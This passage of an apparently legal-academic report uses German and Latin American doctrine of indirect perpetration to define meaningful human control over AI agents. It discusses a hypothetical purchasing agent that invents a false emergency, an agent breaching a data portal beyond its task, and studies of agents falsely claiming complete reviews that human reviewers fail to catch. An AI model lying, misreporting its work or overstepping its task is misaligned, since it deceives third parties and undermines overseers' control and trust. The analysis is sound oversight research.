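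He does not want to make AI systems into subjects either. In his view, criminal law rests on human dignity, and applying it to machines would degrade that dignity. He therefore proposes a third category, *actuantes* (roughly "actants"), for machines that act without being responsible. The Peruvian researcher Ramos-Zaga also argues for this category in *A Insuficiência do Modelo Sujeito Objeto no Direito Penal Contemporâneo*.

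In this article Navarro-Dolmestch only raises the possibility of indirect perpetration through an actant, and he acknowledges that indirect perpetration currently requires a human instrument. In another article from the same year, *Inteligencia artificial como «actuante» en el derecho penal* (2025), he favours treating a person who uses the capabilities of an AI device as an indirect perpetrator. In 2010 Gabriel Hallevy had already proposed applying a model of perpetration through another to AI. Navarro-Dolmestch and Teichmann agree that the existing concept of indirect perpetration requires a human being, but Teichmann wants to keep it that way and Navarro-Dolmestch wants to reinterpret it.

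The new category fits the hospital's purchasing agent quite well. When the agent lied to the supplier, the manager was not using it as she might use a telephone, but the agent also did not commit an offence, as a human clerk would have. However, the category gives no test for when somebody acts through an actant. The BGH required steering in fact even with a human executor, and an AI agent's user would presumably have to meet the same requirement.

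Navarro-Dolmestch draws the boundary of the actant category in a way that makes it less useful for defining control. He classifies a machine given an unlawful purpose as a mere object, like a dog trained to attack anyone it meets. He also accepts the criminal lawyer Mark Dsouza's point that a deliberately used tool remains a tool, even if it is somewhat unpredictable. The hospital's agent would then be an actant, because buying medicine is lawful, while an agent built for fraud would be an object. Yet the fraudulent agent might choose its victims and invent its stories just as freely. Its unlawful purpose shows that its maker is guilty of something, but not that the maker decided which lie the agent would tell to whom.

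At the other extreme, he suggests that a highly autonomous machine may act without any causal link to a human. One of his examples is a trading algorithm that learns to place large orders and cancel them so that it can buy at a lower price after the market has moved. But somebody started that algorithm and gave it money to trade with, so there is a causal link in the ordinary sense. There may be no human who decided that it should manipulate the market, but that is a gap in control rather than in causation.

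### Weapons whose operators lose control

García Alfaraz (2025), in *El uso de las armas autónomas*, asks whether an autonomous weapon can be an instrument in Roxin's sense, and sees two obstacles. The weapon is not a passive instrument, because it has autonomy. Its operator also lacks control over the act, because the weapon's conduct comes from internal processes that the operator cannot inspect and whose outcome the operator's will does not determine. She concludes that control disappears or becomes too small to make anyone a perpetrator. To avoid leaving such cases unpunished, she considers replacing control over the act with control over risks.

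The first obstacle is not very serious, because the bank clerk is not passive either. She has to remember the combination, deceive her colleagues and perhaps improvise when the alarm goes off. Lawyers developed indirect perpetration for executors who think and choose, so an AI agent's choosing some of its steps does not by itself rule out control. If the executor were completely passive, it would be a tool, and indirect perpetration would be unnecessary.

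The second obstacle is more important. García Alfaraz points out that an operator may not know how the weapon reasons and may be unable to predict its actions reliably or correct it after launch. But these three limitations do not always occur together. She is describing weapons that leave the human entirely outside the process, whereas the user of a purchasing agent can often interrupt it or require it to ask before it acts. This gives the user back some control, even though the agent's internal processes remain just as opaque.

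She also accepts that an operator who deliberately directs an autonomous weapon at a group of civilians, knowing that it will fire, is guilty of intentional homicide as a direct or indirect perpetrator. Even if the weapon is as opaque as any other, the operator controls the killing because he chose the victims and released the weapon on them. This suggests that control depends less on understanding every step in the weapon's operation than on which features of the act the human decided. An operator who sends the same weapon into a city to look for enemy fighters has decided much less, and if it kills civilians there, García Alfaraz's doubts about control are justified.

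### Does the ban on analogy matter for a definition?

Teichmann's legal objection to treating software as "another" rests on Article 103(2) of the German constitution, which allows the state to punish an act only if a law made it punishable before it was committed. Courts therefore may not extend a criminal provision beyond its wording to the disadvantage of the accused, even if the new case closely resembles the ones it covers. Teichmann argues that counting machines as "another" would go beyond interpretation and become a forbidden analogy.

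This objection does not apply to someone who only wants to define control. A hospital that borrows the criteria of indirect perpetration to decide how to supervise its AI purchasing agent punishes nobody, so it can use the analogy as engineers and philosophers do and judge it by how well it fits. The ban on analogy would matter again if a prosecutor used the hospital's definition to convict the manager as an indirect perpetrator. A legislature could avoid the problem by passing a sufficiently clear law in advance, because the ban only prevents courts from stretching old offences.

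But Teichmann also has objections that do not depend on punishment. One is that software has no deficit for anyone to exploit, and this does count against copying will-domination directly. A user who types a threat into an agent's instructions may change its output, but the agent has no daughter in danger and no freedom to lose. Its lack of guilt does not give the user power over it either, and the case of the eleven-year-old shows that this is true even for humans. Neither of the two standard cases therefore provides a test for AI agents, but the more general requirement behind them, that someone settle whether and how the act happens, still applies.

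Another objection is that if control means only the ability to steer, there is no reason to call it indirect, since people also steer tools. One can concede this when defining control. The hospital doesn't need to know whether lawyers would call the manager a direct or an indirect perpetrator, as long as the test shows when her steering has failed.

He also warns that a broad concept of control would treat people who only supply infrastructure or write malicious code as perpetrators. The operator of the infrastructure may seem central to everything that happens on it without having decided on any particular attack. The same applies to a company that hosts thousands of AI agents and can technically shut them all down. A definition of meaningful human control therefore has to be tied to the particular act, because otherwise the largest hosting company would always count as being in control.

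### Steering before and after

Teichmann distinguishes two ways of steering attack code that runs by itself. Attackers steer it beforehand when they set up the process and choose its parameters, and afterwards when they can still change or stop it. For example, someone who rents a botnet may choose a website, set the length of the attack and start a flood of data that overwhelms the site. Whoever commands the botnet can usually stop the flood during the attack. In a ransomware attack, software encrypts the victim's files and the attackers demand payment for the key. Teichmann argues that they have control mainly after the encryption, because the key lets them decide whether the damage continues.

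A person can steer beforehand without being able to steer afterwards, or the reverse. Someone who plants a bomb with a timer settles everything beforehand and may be unable to stop it afterwards, but still controls the explosion. Teichmann similarly holds that an attacker who can no longer stop a program remains the direct perpetrator, although being unable to stop it may affect how far their intent reached. By contrast, a manager who gives her agent a bare goal but reads and corrects each message before it goes out steers little beforehand and a great deal afterwards.

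When several people take part in an attack, Teichmann asks who determines its target, time, intensity and termination, and who holds key technical positions such as the kill switch. He uses these questions to distinguish the roles of the human participants, and he insists that the system remains a tool. The same questions could test whether anyone controls an AI agent, though this is an inference of this report, not Teichmann's claim. One would ask who decided whom or what an act affected, when it happened, how far it went and whether it continued. If only the agent decided one of these, no human controlled that feature of the act.

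Suppose the hospital manager gives a detailed instruction. The agent is to email three approved suppliers at noon on Monday, use a text she has written, offer no more than the list price, and show her every reply before answering it. In the original example she only told the agent to obtain the medicine by Friday. The four questions then have different answers for the agent's messages to suppliers:

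| Question | Detailed instruction | Bare goal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The manager names the three suppliers. | The agent finds a supplier that is keeping stock for emergencies. |
| Time | The manager sets the hour. | The agent picks any time before Friday. |
| Intensity | The manager writes the text and limits the price. | The agent decides how much to offer and what to claim. |
| Termination | The exchange stops unless the manager approves the next message. | The manager can switch the agent off, but learns of the lie only after the supplier has released the stock. |

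The manager controls every point of the messages when she gives the detailed instruction. When she gives only the bare goal, she controls the purpose and the deadline, and the agent decides the rest. Under the test, she therefore controls the decision to seek the medicine but not the lie.

The same questions help to explain why, in the BGH decision, it was not enough that the uncle chose the victim and suggested the weapon. The boy was to choose the time and work out the details, and the uncle could not have intervened at the shelter. By contrast, García Alfaraz's operator, who points an autonomous weapon at civilians, also chooses the time by releasing it, and leaves little undecided that matters to the victims.

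One can derive a threshold for control from these cases. A human who leaves an important feature of an act open must be able to settle it before the act takes effect. The bomber leaves nothing open and so needs no power to intervene. The manager who gives only a goal leaves the content of the messages open, and would control them only if she saw each one in time to change it. Eisele reasons similarly about children when he asks whether the adult kept some influence over later events, for instance by giving further instructions or checking on the child.

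The rules on criminal attempts help identify when the human must have this power. For the BGH, a person who acts through someone else usually begins an attempt when they have finished influencing the executor and let the executor go, expecting the act to follow soon. If it remains uncertain whether and when the executor will act, the influence was only preparation. Teichmann applies a comparable idea to software, where an attempt begins when the botnet starts flooding a particular target, not when it is built. This suggests assessing human control at the last moment before the act can no longer be undone or needs nothing more from anyone. For the lie, that moment is on Wednesday, just before the agent sends the message.

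The answers may be different people, and not always the person who started the system. In one of Coco's scenarios, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly alters the data an enemy state uses to train its targeting system, so that the system mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. Enemy soldiers then launch the weapon without knowing about the change. They choose when to attack and may be able to call it off, but the specialist has chosen what the weapon will hit. Likewise, a vendor that trains a purchasing agent to press reluctant suppliers has some control over how forceful the agent's messages are, even if the vendor has never heard of the hospital.

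An important limitation of the test is that a written instruction shows what the manager wanted, not necessarily what the agent will do. If the agent often ignores her text and composes its own, she has not settled the content of the messages, however detailed her instruction. Whether she has control beforehand therefore depends on how reliably this agent follows such instructions, which the hospital would have to find out by testing it.

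### Excess

Excess is what an executor does beyond the plan of the person behind them. If the bank clerk empties the safe as ordered and also stabs a colleague she has always hated, the robber controlled the theft but not the stabbing. Minor departures from the plan are not excess, so the robber still controlled the theft if the clerk carries the money out by the back door instead of the front.

Software can also go further than its user planned. Teichmann mentions a flood of data that disrupts systems besides the target, and a computer worm that spreads faster than its author expected. He asks whether the outcome realized the danger the attacker created or came from an atypical course of events, and whether the attacker's intent covered it. He does not treat such outcomes as independent acts by the software. He considers that the attacker's intent may not cover an escalation that a program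 carries out by itself under certain conditions, which could leave only liability for negligence.

In the hospital example, whether the lie is an excess depends on the manager's instruction. If she supplied a text and the agent replaced it with a false story, the agent clearly went beyond her plan. If she only asked for the medicine by Friday, her plan didn't cover the messages, so the lie did not exceed it. The uncle's case was similar. A killing at a time the boy chose would have been exactly what the uncle wanted, so it would not have been an excess, but the uncle still would not have controlled it.

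So a person may lack control because the agent departed from the plan or because the plan didn't cover what the agent did. A manager whose agent doesn't follow her instructions needs a more reliable agent, or a check that catches departures before they take effect, but a manager who gave no instructions about the messages can begin by writing some.

A company could also abuse the concept of excess by telling all its agents never to do anything unlawful, and then describing every unlawful act as an excess that nobody controlled. A general prohibition steers an agent only if it changes what the agent does. If the agent would have told the same lie without the prohibition, then issuing it did not determine whether the agent lied. It would also be odd to treat a lack of human control as a defence, when the demand for human control exists to prevent that situation.

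Much depends on knowing the plan. Suppose, for example, that an AI company's agent breaks into a public health insurer's data portal in June and the government does not hear about it until September.

If a person told the agent to break into that portal, the breach was part of the plan, and that person chose at least the target. If someone gave the agent another task, and it entered the portal to complete that task and overstepped the task's limits, the breach was an excess. If the task set no such limits, the breach resulted from a choice that somebody left open. In the last two cases, the person who assigned the task did not control the breach unless they could foresee and stop it. Telling the government in September could help it limit the consequences, but could not give anyone control over what the agent had done in June.

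Whoever deploys such agents may still be liable for a breach they did not control. Under Teichmann's approach, a negligence case would depend partly on whether the breach was a typical danger of the system or an atypical course of events. A company might argue that the first such breach was atypical. Once that breach is public, this is harder to argue for a similar agent with similar access, even though the company has no more control over the second breach than it had over the first.

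## Control through greater knowledge

The doctor in the syringe example controls the injection because he knows that the syringe contains poison, while the nurse thinks it contains a painkiller. He does not threaten her, and she is an adult who can answer for what she does. His control is knowledge-domination, which means control by knowing something decisive about the act that the executor does not know. Koch requires that the person behind know more in the concrete situation than the person who acts, and deliberately exploit that person's error or ignorance.

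The person behind must know the decisive fact that the person acting does not, but need not know more in general. The nurse may well know more than the doctor about giving injections and about the patient. She lacks only the fact that turns the treatment into a killing. The person behind must also use the other person's ignorance of that fact. A porter who overheard the doctor's plan knows the fact too, but he does not control the injection, because he is not using the nurse's ignorance to bring anything about.

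Greater knowledge may not be enough if the executor has a duty to find out the truth. Suppose a witness lies in court and the judges send an innocent person to prison. According to Koch, most scholars consider the witness an indirect perpetrator of false imprisonment. Koch disagrees. He argues that the witness influences the decision without controlling it, because a criminal court has to investigate the facts and weigh the evidence freely. He is more willing to see control when someone lies to a police officer to get an enemy arrested, since the officer has no duty to investigate as thoroughly.

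### Not knowing the harm, and thinking it permitted

The nurse's error is the strongest kind, because she does not know she is doing harm and so never decides to do it. The person in error can even be the victim. In the Sirius case, a man promised a woman a new body to persuade her to try to electrocute herself.

Other executors know what they are doing but wrongly think the law permits it. Koch imagines a professor of criminal law who cannot mark exams because a neighbour's child is too noisy. The professor tells the child's father that parents still have the right to beat their children as punishment, knowing that this is false. The father trusts the professor and beats the child. If the father could not have avoided the mistake, he acts without guilt, and the professor is the indirect perpetrator.

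An executor who could have avoided such a mistake remains guilty, although the court may reduce the sentence. In 1988, the BGH had to decide whether someone else can control an act through such a person. *Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)* (Kretschmer, 2020) reproduces the facts of this judgment, known as the Cat King case. A woman, H, and a man, P, lived with R, an impressionable police officer who was in love with H. H and P used acting tricks, mystical rituals and pretended clairvoyance to convince R that a being called the Cat King had embodied evil for thousands of years and was threatening the world.

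When H learned that her former boyfriend had married, she decided out of hatred and jealousy to have R kill the man's wife. P, who wanted to be rid of a rival, presumably R, tacitly agreed. H told R that the Cat King demanded the wife as a human sacrifice and would otherwise destroy millions of people. R realized that this would be murder and tried to get out of it by citing the commandment against killing, but H and P replied that the commandment did not apply to a divine mission. In July 1986 R went to the wife's flower shop, pretended to want roses and stabbed her from behind with a knife P had given him. Passers-by came to her aid, and she survived.

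The trial court sentenced H and P to life imprisonment for attempted murder. It sentenced R to nine years and ordered him placed in a psychiatric hospital. The BGH agreed that R was guilty. He believed he was saving millions, but the law does not allow anyone to kill one innocent person to save others. He could have recognized this if he had thought harder or asked someone he trusted.

The judges nevertheless held that H and P had committed the crime through R. At the time of the act, an executor who could have avoided a mistake about the law is just as unaware of doing wrong as one who could not. Whether the person behind the executor has control therefore depends on the kind and scope of the error and on how strongly that person influenced the executor, which courts must assess case by case. H and P had created R's delusion, steered the planning and exploited a relationship that he could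 hardly escape.

Kretschmer objects that a secular legal system should give no weight to a superstition. He argues that, under the court's reasoning, R would have gone unpunished if the Cat King had demanded only the destruction of a picture. But he accepts that the question about H and P would remain, because R would still have been guilty despite his diminished responsibility. The objection changes little for a definition of control, because H and P had the same hold over R whatever legal effect his belief had.

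### Executors who are guilty themselves

The Cat King judgment conflicts with the responsibility principle, the view that nobody controls an act through a person who is fully responsible for it. Defenders of the principle would treat H and P as instigators. Kretschmer points out that their rule offers more legal certainty than the court's case-by-case assessment, because it depends on a finding about the executor's guilt that the court must make anyway.

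Teaching materials from Universität Tübingen (2025) give another argument that the person behind does not control the act when the executor makes an avoidable mistake about whether it is forbidden. The only legal test is whether the executor could have known that the act was forbidden, so the executor is responsible for an avoidable mistake. On this view, the person behind cannot have overriding control if the executor keeps some responsibility. The materials also include the reply that several people control a crime they commit jointly, so one person's responsibility does not rule out another's control.

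Roxin went further than the Cat King judgment and accepted control through some executors who know that they are committing a crime. One disputed case concerns a mistake about the victim. In Koch's version, a man learns that a gunman is lying in wait for him. He sends an enemy of his to the spot under a pretext, and in the dusk the gunman mistakes the enemy for his target and shoots him. As Hefendehl summarizes the dispute in his 2023–24 lecture notes, *Täterschaftliche Tatbegehung (Teil 3)*, Roxin holds that redirecting the gunman towards somebody else makes the killing a different act, and that only the man who redirected him has an overview of it.

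Opponents answer that the gunman meant to kill the person in front of him and did so. His mistake about the person's identity is legally irrelevant, so he is fully responsible. Koch adds that the decision to kill was the gunman's alone. But if the man who set the trap had no control, it is hard to say what he is guilty of. He did not instigate the killing, because the gunman had already decided to kill. Koch would call him a helper at most, while Hefendehl records the objection that he did not further the gunman's crime either.

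The other disputed mistake is about the extent of the damage. In Koch's example, someone gets a man who knows nothing about art to destroy a Kandinsky by telling him it is worthless scribbling. In a similar case from Hefendehl, the executor slips someone a substance, expecting it to cause a few hours of stomach ache, but it causes days of cramps and a hospital stay, as the person behind foresaw. Roxin would find that the person behind has control in such cases because the executor is responsible for only a small part of the damage, and because knowing its full extent might have deterred them.

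Defenders of the responsibility principle see no need for this, because an instigator already faces the same range of punishment as a perpetrator. Koch also finds no workable way to tell which errors matter. For example, if the man who destroyed the painting had thought it was worth a thousand euros instead of nothing, it is unclear whether the person who deceived him would still have control.

Scholars do not even agree on which view prevails. Koch wrote in 2008 that most scholars accepted control where the executor was wrong about the extent of the damage, and probably also where the executor was wrong about the victim. Hefendehl describes Roxin's view on the extent of the damage as a minority view. In *Übersicht*, a 2024–25 overview for students, Kunovic, Schäfer and Wache report that the prevailing view accepts control where the executor makes an avoidable mistake about the law but rejects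 it where someone manipulates the executor into hitting the wrong victim.

The weakest kind of error, which concerns only a motive, is much less disputed. If someone falsely tells a man that another man is sleeping with his wife, and the husband beats the other man up, the liar does not control the beating. Hefendehl cites Roxin himself for this result. The husband knows whom he is hitting and what he is doing to him, and is wrong only about his reason.

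Koch applies the same reasoning to a doctor who falsely tells his lover's husband that he has incurable cancer, expecting the husband to kill himself, which he does. Some scholars consider the doctor an indirect perpetrator because the husband's decision was not truly voluntary. Koch disagrees, partly because a fatal diagnosis does not inevitably or regularly lead to suicide.

Much of this dispute does not carry over to AI agents. An agent is never responsible under criminal law, so the responsibility principle never rules out human control of one. The factual disagreement remains, and Roxin's approach to the ambush has an advantage for defining control, though this is an inference from his argument. The gunman decided that somebody would die, and the man who set the trap chose the victim. A test that treats the choice of target as a separate question can cover both decisions, whereas a test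 that allows only one controller must leave one out.

### What the manager knows and what the agent knows

For this condition, an AI agent knows something if the information is available to it and can affect its next step. The comparison does not depend on whether the agent also understands the information as a person would.

The hospital manager usually knows more than her purchasing agent about the goal and its context. She knows which patients need the medicine, how long the remaining stock will last and how much the hospital values its relationship with a supplier. The agent usually has more information about the steps. It has the supplier's replies, the text of every message it has sent and the results of every search, while the manager may see only a summary on Friday.

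Sometimes the manager's greater knowledge does give her control. Suppose she tells the agent that patients will die over the weekend without the drug, although she knows this is false, and the agent repeats the claim to the supplier. She is then in the doctor's position, and the agent is in the nurse's. She controls the false claim because she alone knows it is false and uses the agent's ignorance to have it passed on.

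In the original example, the agent invented the claim. The manager still knows more about the patients than the agent does, and she would see that the message was false if she read it. But she does not know the message exists, and until she does, her knowledge of the context cannot give her control over the lie. The condition is therefore not met.

Many of an agent's acts will fail the condition for the same reason, since people delegate work largely to avoid following each step. A manager therefore cannot rely on her better grasp of the goal as evidence that she controls how the agent pursues it. Other kinds of control are still possible. The robber who holds the clerk's daughter hostage may know less about the safe than the clerk does, but he controls the theft through his threat.

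The kinds of error also suggest what a supervisor most needs to know. If the manager approves an order without knowing that it uses up another hospital's emergency stock, she is as ignorant of the harm as the nurse. If she knows about the harm but thinks the order is for ten boxes when it is for a thousand, she is wrong about its extent, and how much that matters is disputable. If she knows the supplier, the quantity, the price and the messages, but not why the agent preferred this supplier, she is at most wrong about a motive.

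A supervisor can therefore control a purchase even if she cannot inspect the agent's internal processes, as long as she knows what it is about to do, to whom and with what effect. The agent's reasons matter more when it performs many acts, as with the AI secretary that kept declining meetings with students.

### What reviewers detect

The manager could try to make up for her ignorance by reading the agent's reports. That works only if the reports are accurate or she notices when they are not.

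*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report truthfully on what they have read. Twelve models were given five tasks, such as reviewing a set of mathematical proofs or checking a billing service for security flaws. Every file fitted within the amount of text a model can handle at once. A program checked each agent's record to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

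Despite this lenient standard, the agents covered every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final report was misleading. Just over half of the incomplete reviews explicitly claimed to be complete, and others did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. No one had told the agents to lie or pressured them.

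False reports also occur outside tests. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct from Reddit posts, and 10.3% of them concerned agents that misreported their own actions. In one complaint, an agent said it had updated fifteen files but had left one of them unchanged. These posts cannot show how common the problem is, since people post only about failures they notice.

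Mittal's group also showed 73 experienced users short scenarios and asked how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Users thought the failures they rated as more serious would be harder to notice. These ratings reflect what people expect, but experiments in which people check an agent's work suggest something similar.

In the most detailed of these experiments, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks the code was correct, in two it had a visible fault that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a hidden fault that passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could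 discover this by entering a charge and an equal refund.

Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, a participant's test produced evidence of the fault, but the participant did not see what it meant. So a manager with the complete log may still not know what the agent did.

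Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants fixed 28% in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. The results varied greatly with the task, from 8% to 75%, so the average is a poor guide to how many faults people would find in other work.

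Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with twelve employees of a technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Six times the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

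In the second study, participants judged answers the agent had already produced. When they accepted a wrong one, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Participants found errors faster with it, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, too small a difference to mean much with twelve people. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The display seems to have made them feel better informed without making them much better at finding errors.

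People also miss errors in other people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a scientific paper, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. So part of the difficulty is in reviewing itself. But a human author has usually followed the work from beginning to end, while an agent's work may not have been followed that way by anyone.

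Some evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in.

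This is probably because clinicians can compare such a note with what they know about the patient from other sources. The hospital manager could do the same with a message about dying patients, but not with a report that the agent has contacted every approved supplier. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

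These experiments do not show how often the hospital manager would miss a lie. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research for relying mostly on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Participants in such studies know they are being tested, which might make them more careful than usual, but they also have less at stake. The exact percentages may not hold for the manager, but one can still conclude that a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that she knows what the agent did.

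### Is it enough to know the agent's tendencies?

One could reply that the manager does not need to know about each message, since managers of human staff do not read every email and rely on knowing how their employees tend to work. Wood's account of control supports this reply because it requires foresight and limits, but not knowledge of every step.

The doctrine requires more, because it compares what people know in the concrete situation. In 100 runs reported by Smyth and colleagues, the model Claude Opus 5 covered every file 39 times, admitted a gap 25 times and falsely claimed a complete review 36 times. Suppose the manager knows these figures and asks the same model to review the hospital's supply contracts, and it reports that it has read them all. Even if the model also claimed a complete review in all 39 runs where it covered every file, 36 of those 75 claims, or 48%, were false.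 So although she knows how often the model made false claims in the test, she has almost no idea whether this report is true.

An agent's tendency can be strong enough that someone who knows of it can predict what the agent will do in a particular case. Gemini 3.1 Pro never covered every file in its 40 runs, so someone who gave it a similar task could be fairly sure that the review would be incomplete. Koch's reasoning about the false diagnosis leaves room for control based on such a tendency, since he denied that the doctor had control partly because suicide does not regularly follow such news. If an agent nearly always invented an emergency when a supplier hesitated, a manager who counted on this would have much the same control over the lie as if she had written it. But even a very strong tendency may not be enough to predict important details. Gemini's user would know that the review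 had gaps, but not which files were missing.

Knowledge of an agent's tendencies is also limited to the conditions in which someone observed them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tests before deployment cannot list every sequence of actions, because developers design agents to work flexibly across many contexts. If the vendor updates the model, the manager's figures will describe a version she no longer uses. This also weakens the comparison with human staff, whose habits rarely change overnight.

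So the reply is right about some decisions and wrong about others. Because the manager knows that the agent often overstates its work, she controls the decision whether to use it for contracts at all. But to control what happens with a particular report, she needs to know whether that report is true. She could find out as Smyth's group did, by having a program compare the list of files with the agent's record of what it opened. That would reveal an unread contract before she relied on the review, but it would not reveal a lie in an email to a supplier. To catch the lie, someone would have to compare the email with the facts about the patients.

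## Control through an organization of replaceable executors

Officials controlled the Nazi murders from their desks, but neither threats nor the officials' greater knowledge can explain that control. The people who carried out their orders generally knew that they were killing, and courts could hold them fully responsible for it.

Adolf Eichmann, an SS lieutenant colonel, ran the Berlin office that organized the murder of the European Jews. Israel tried him in Jerusalem in 1961. Brodt and Santos (2021), in *O domínio por organização no direito comparado*, explain why the judges found his role hard to classify. There was no reliable evidence that he had personally killed anyone, and he had neither deceived nor coerced his subordinates. But calling him a mere instigator or helper would have understated his importance. The judges treated him as a perpetrator without specifying what kind.

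Some lawyers had seen the problem earlier. In 1946 Gustav Radbruch, a professor and former minister of justice, wrote that someone who abuses a right of command for criminal purposes is an indirect perpetrator, but, as Czisnik recounts, he did not develop the idea. At Nuremberg, the American prosecutor Robert Jackson described a pyramid of power outside the law, with a single system of command, and used this description to charge whole organizations with conspiracy, which treats the members as partners in a common plan. The conspiracy model fitted the dictatorship badly. The judges would not treat Hitler's cabinet as a conspiracy, because nobody had shown that it had acted as a group after 1937. Czisnik sees the missing cabinet meetings as a sign that the regime depended on blind obedience to a remote leader.

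### Roxin's conditions

Roxin's 1963 article gave three conditions under which a leader can control people who are free to refuse, and decades later he added a fourth.

The leader must have power of command, meaning a position at any level of the apparatus from which they can give orders to subordinates. They can have this power whether they thought of the crime or are passing on an order from above. For Roxin, the decisive factor is that leaders can direct their part of the organization without leaving the people they call on to decide whether the offence is committed. Eichmann both received and gave orders, so he was a perpetrator, as were the men above him. This condition excludes people who have influence but no authority, such as advisers. It also allows several people at different levels to control the same killing.

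The apparatus must also have detached itself from the law. In 1963 Roxin was thinking mainly of criminal states, though he also mentioned criminal gangs. He later required only that the organization be detached from the law in the area of its criminal activity. Its members must act as organs of a leadership whose authority they accept, not on their own account and against the group's aims. Czisnik notes that Roxin never explained exactly when an organization is detached. The condition makes sense because an order to kill would meet resistance in an ordinary public authority, where an official who refused could turn to colleagues, superiors or a court. The leader of a detached apparatus need not expect such resistance or appeals.

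Most of the argument that the leader controls the crime depends on the executors being replaceable. If one member of the apparatus drops out, somebody else takes over, so the leader does not have to win over a particular person, as an instigator does. Brodt and Santos say the leader's order is almost certain to succeed. Eichmann's lawyer tried to use replaceability as a defence, arguing that the crimes would have happened anyway. Roxin replied that people who commit an offence remain responsible for it even if someone else would otherwise have committed it.

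Roxin later added the condition of heightened readiness, meaning that members of such an apparatus are considerably more willing to commit the act than other people would be. They may want promotion, fear for their position or tell themselves that a refusal would change nothing. *Beteiligung an organisatorischen Machtapparaten* (Orozco López, 2018) discusses related theories by Schroeder and Heinrich, which start from the executor's resolve or inclination to act. Readiness explains why the first person usually obeys, and if he refuses, someone else can replace him. Readiness may also help explain control over specialists such as Staschynskij, the agent with the poison pistol, whom a secret service could not have replaced quickly.

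### The National Defence Council

The BGH addressed organizational control in BGH (1994), a case against three members of the National Defence Council, which directed East Germany's defence and border security. The case concerned seven people who died from 1971 to 1989 while trying to cross the border between East and West Germany. The trial court convicted two of the men of instigating manslaughter and the third of aiding it. It ruled out indirect perpetration under East German law because the border guards were responsible for their own acts. The BGH instead found all three men guilty of manslaughter as perpetrators.

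None of them had fired a shot. The council passed resolutions, and the defence minister turned these into annual orders, which went down to the border troops. Commanders told the soldiers that a successful escape would have "consequences" for them, and commended those who prevented one, even if the refugee died. In 1984 two guards killed a twenty-year-old who was trying to climb the Berlin Wall with a ladder. Their superiors praised them and objected only to the amount of ammunition they had used.

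Mines killed five of the seven people. Four of the five were killed by a type that soldiers mounted on the border fence and that fired splinters at anyone who set it off. In tests, it fatally injured 75% of the animals it hit. One of the defendants asked in 1971 whether the mine could fire hard rubber balls instead, but Erich Honecker, who chaired the council, decided to keep the splinters. The council learned about injuries at the border from the minister's regular reports. In 1983 it agreed to changes in the installations, and the mines were gone by 1985.

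German judges have since used a looser formula than Roxin's conditions. According to a headnote on HRRS, an online collection of German criminal judgments, a person can be an indirect perpetrator through a fully responsible executor if they use an organizational structure in which their contribution sets off regular processes. The person must know about these circumstances and want the result as the outcome of their own action. Judges also look in particular at whether the person exploits the executor's unconditional readiness to commit the offence. The headnote does not mention replaceability or detachment from the law. Requiring the person to want the result recalls the old test of will, which Roxin had wanted to replace.

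### Businesses and militias

The headnote lists businesses and business-like structures alongside states and command hierarchies. A later headnote on HRRS refers to command hierarchies of the most varied kinds. *Der ökonomische Täterbegriff* notes that Roxin himself rejected the extension to businesses because they generally operate within the law.

Brodt and Santos report the same dispute in Brazil. One side argues that companies are not detached from the law and that their employees are not replaceable in the required sense. The other side replies that requiring detachment is artificial and does not match how crime works in practice. For ordinary firms, Roxin has the better argument. An accountant whose manager tells her to falsify an invoice can refuse, report him and challenge her dismissal in court, so the manager cannot count on her obedience. But Roxin's later wording might cover a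 department that has falsified invoices for years and driven out everyone who objected, because that wording requires detachment only in the area of the criminal activity.

In a case before Brazil's Supreme Court, Judge Rosa Weber dropped the conditions altogether. The defendants had allegedly paid members of Congress to vote with the government, and a bank was involved. Weber compared company directors with generals who plan attacks from their offices. She accepted a presumption that directors are the perpetrators of crimes committed through their company unless they show that they had no power to decide. Brodt and Santos criticize both the presumption and the unreflective extension of organizational control to companies. Under the same presumption for AI, the chief executive would count as controlling every agent the company runs until somebody proved otherwise, even though the word "meaningful"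 was supposed to exclude such nominal control.

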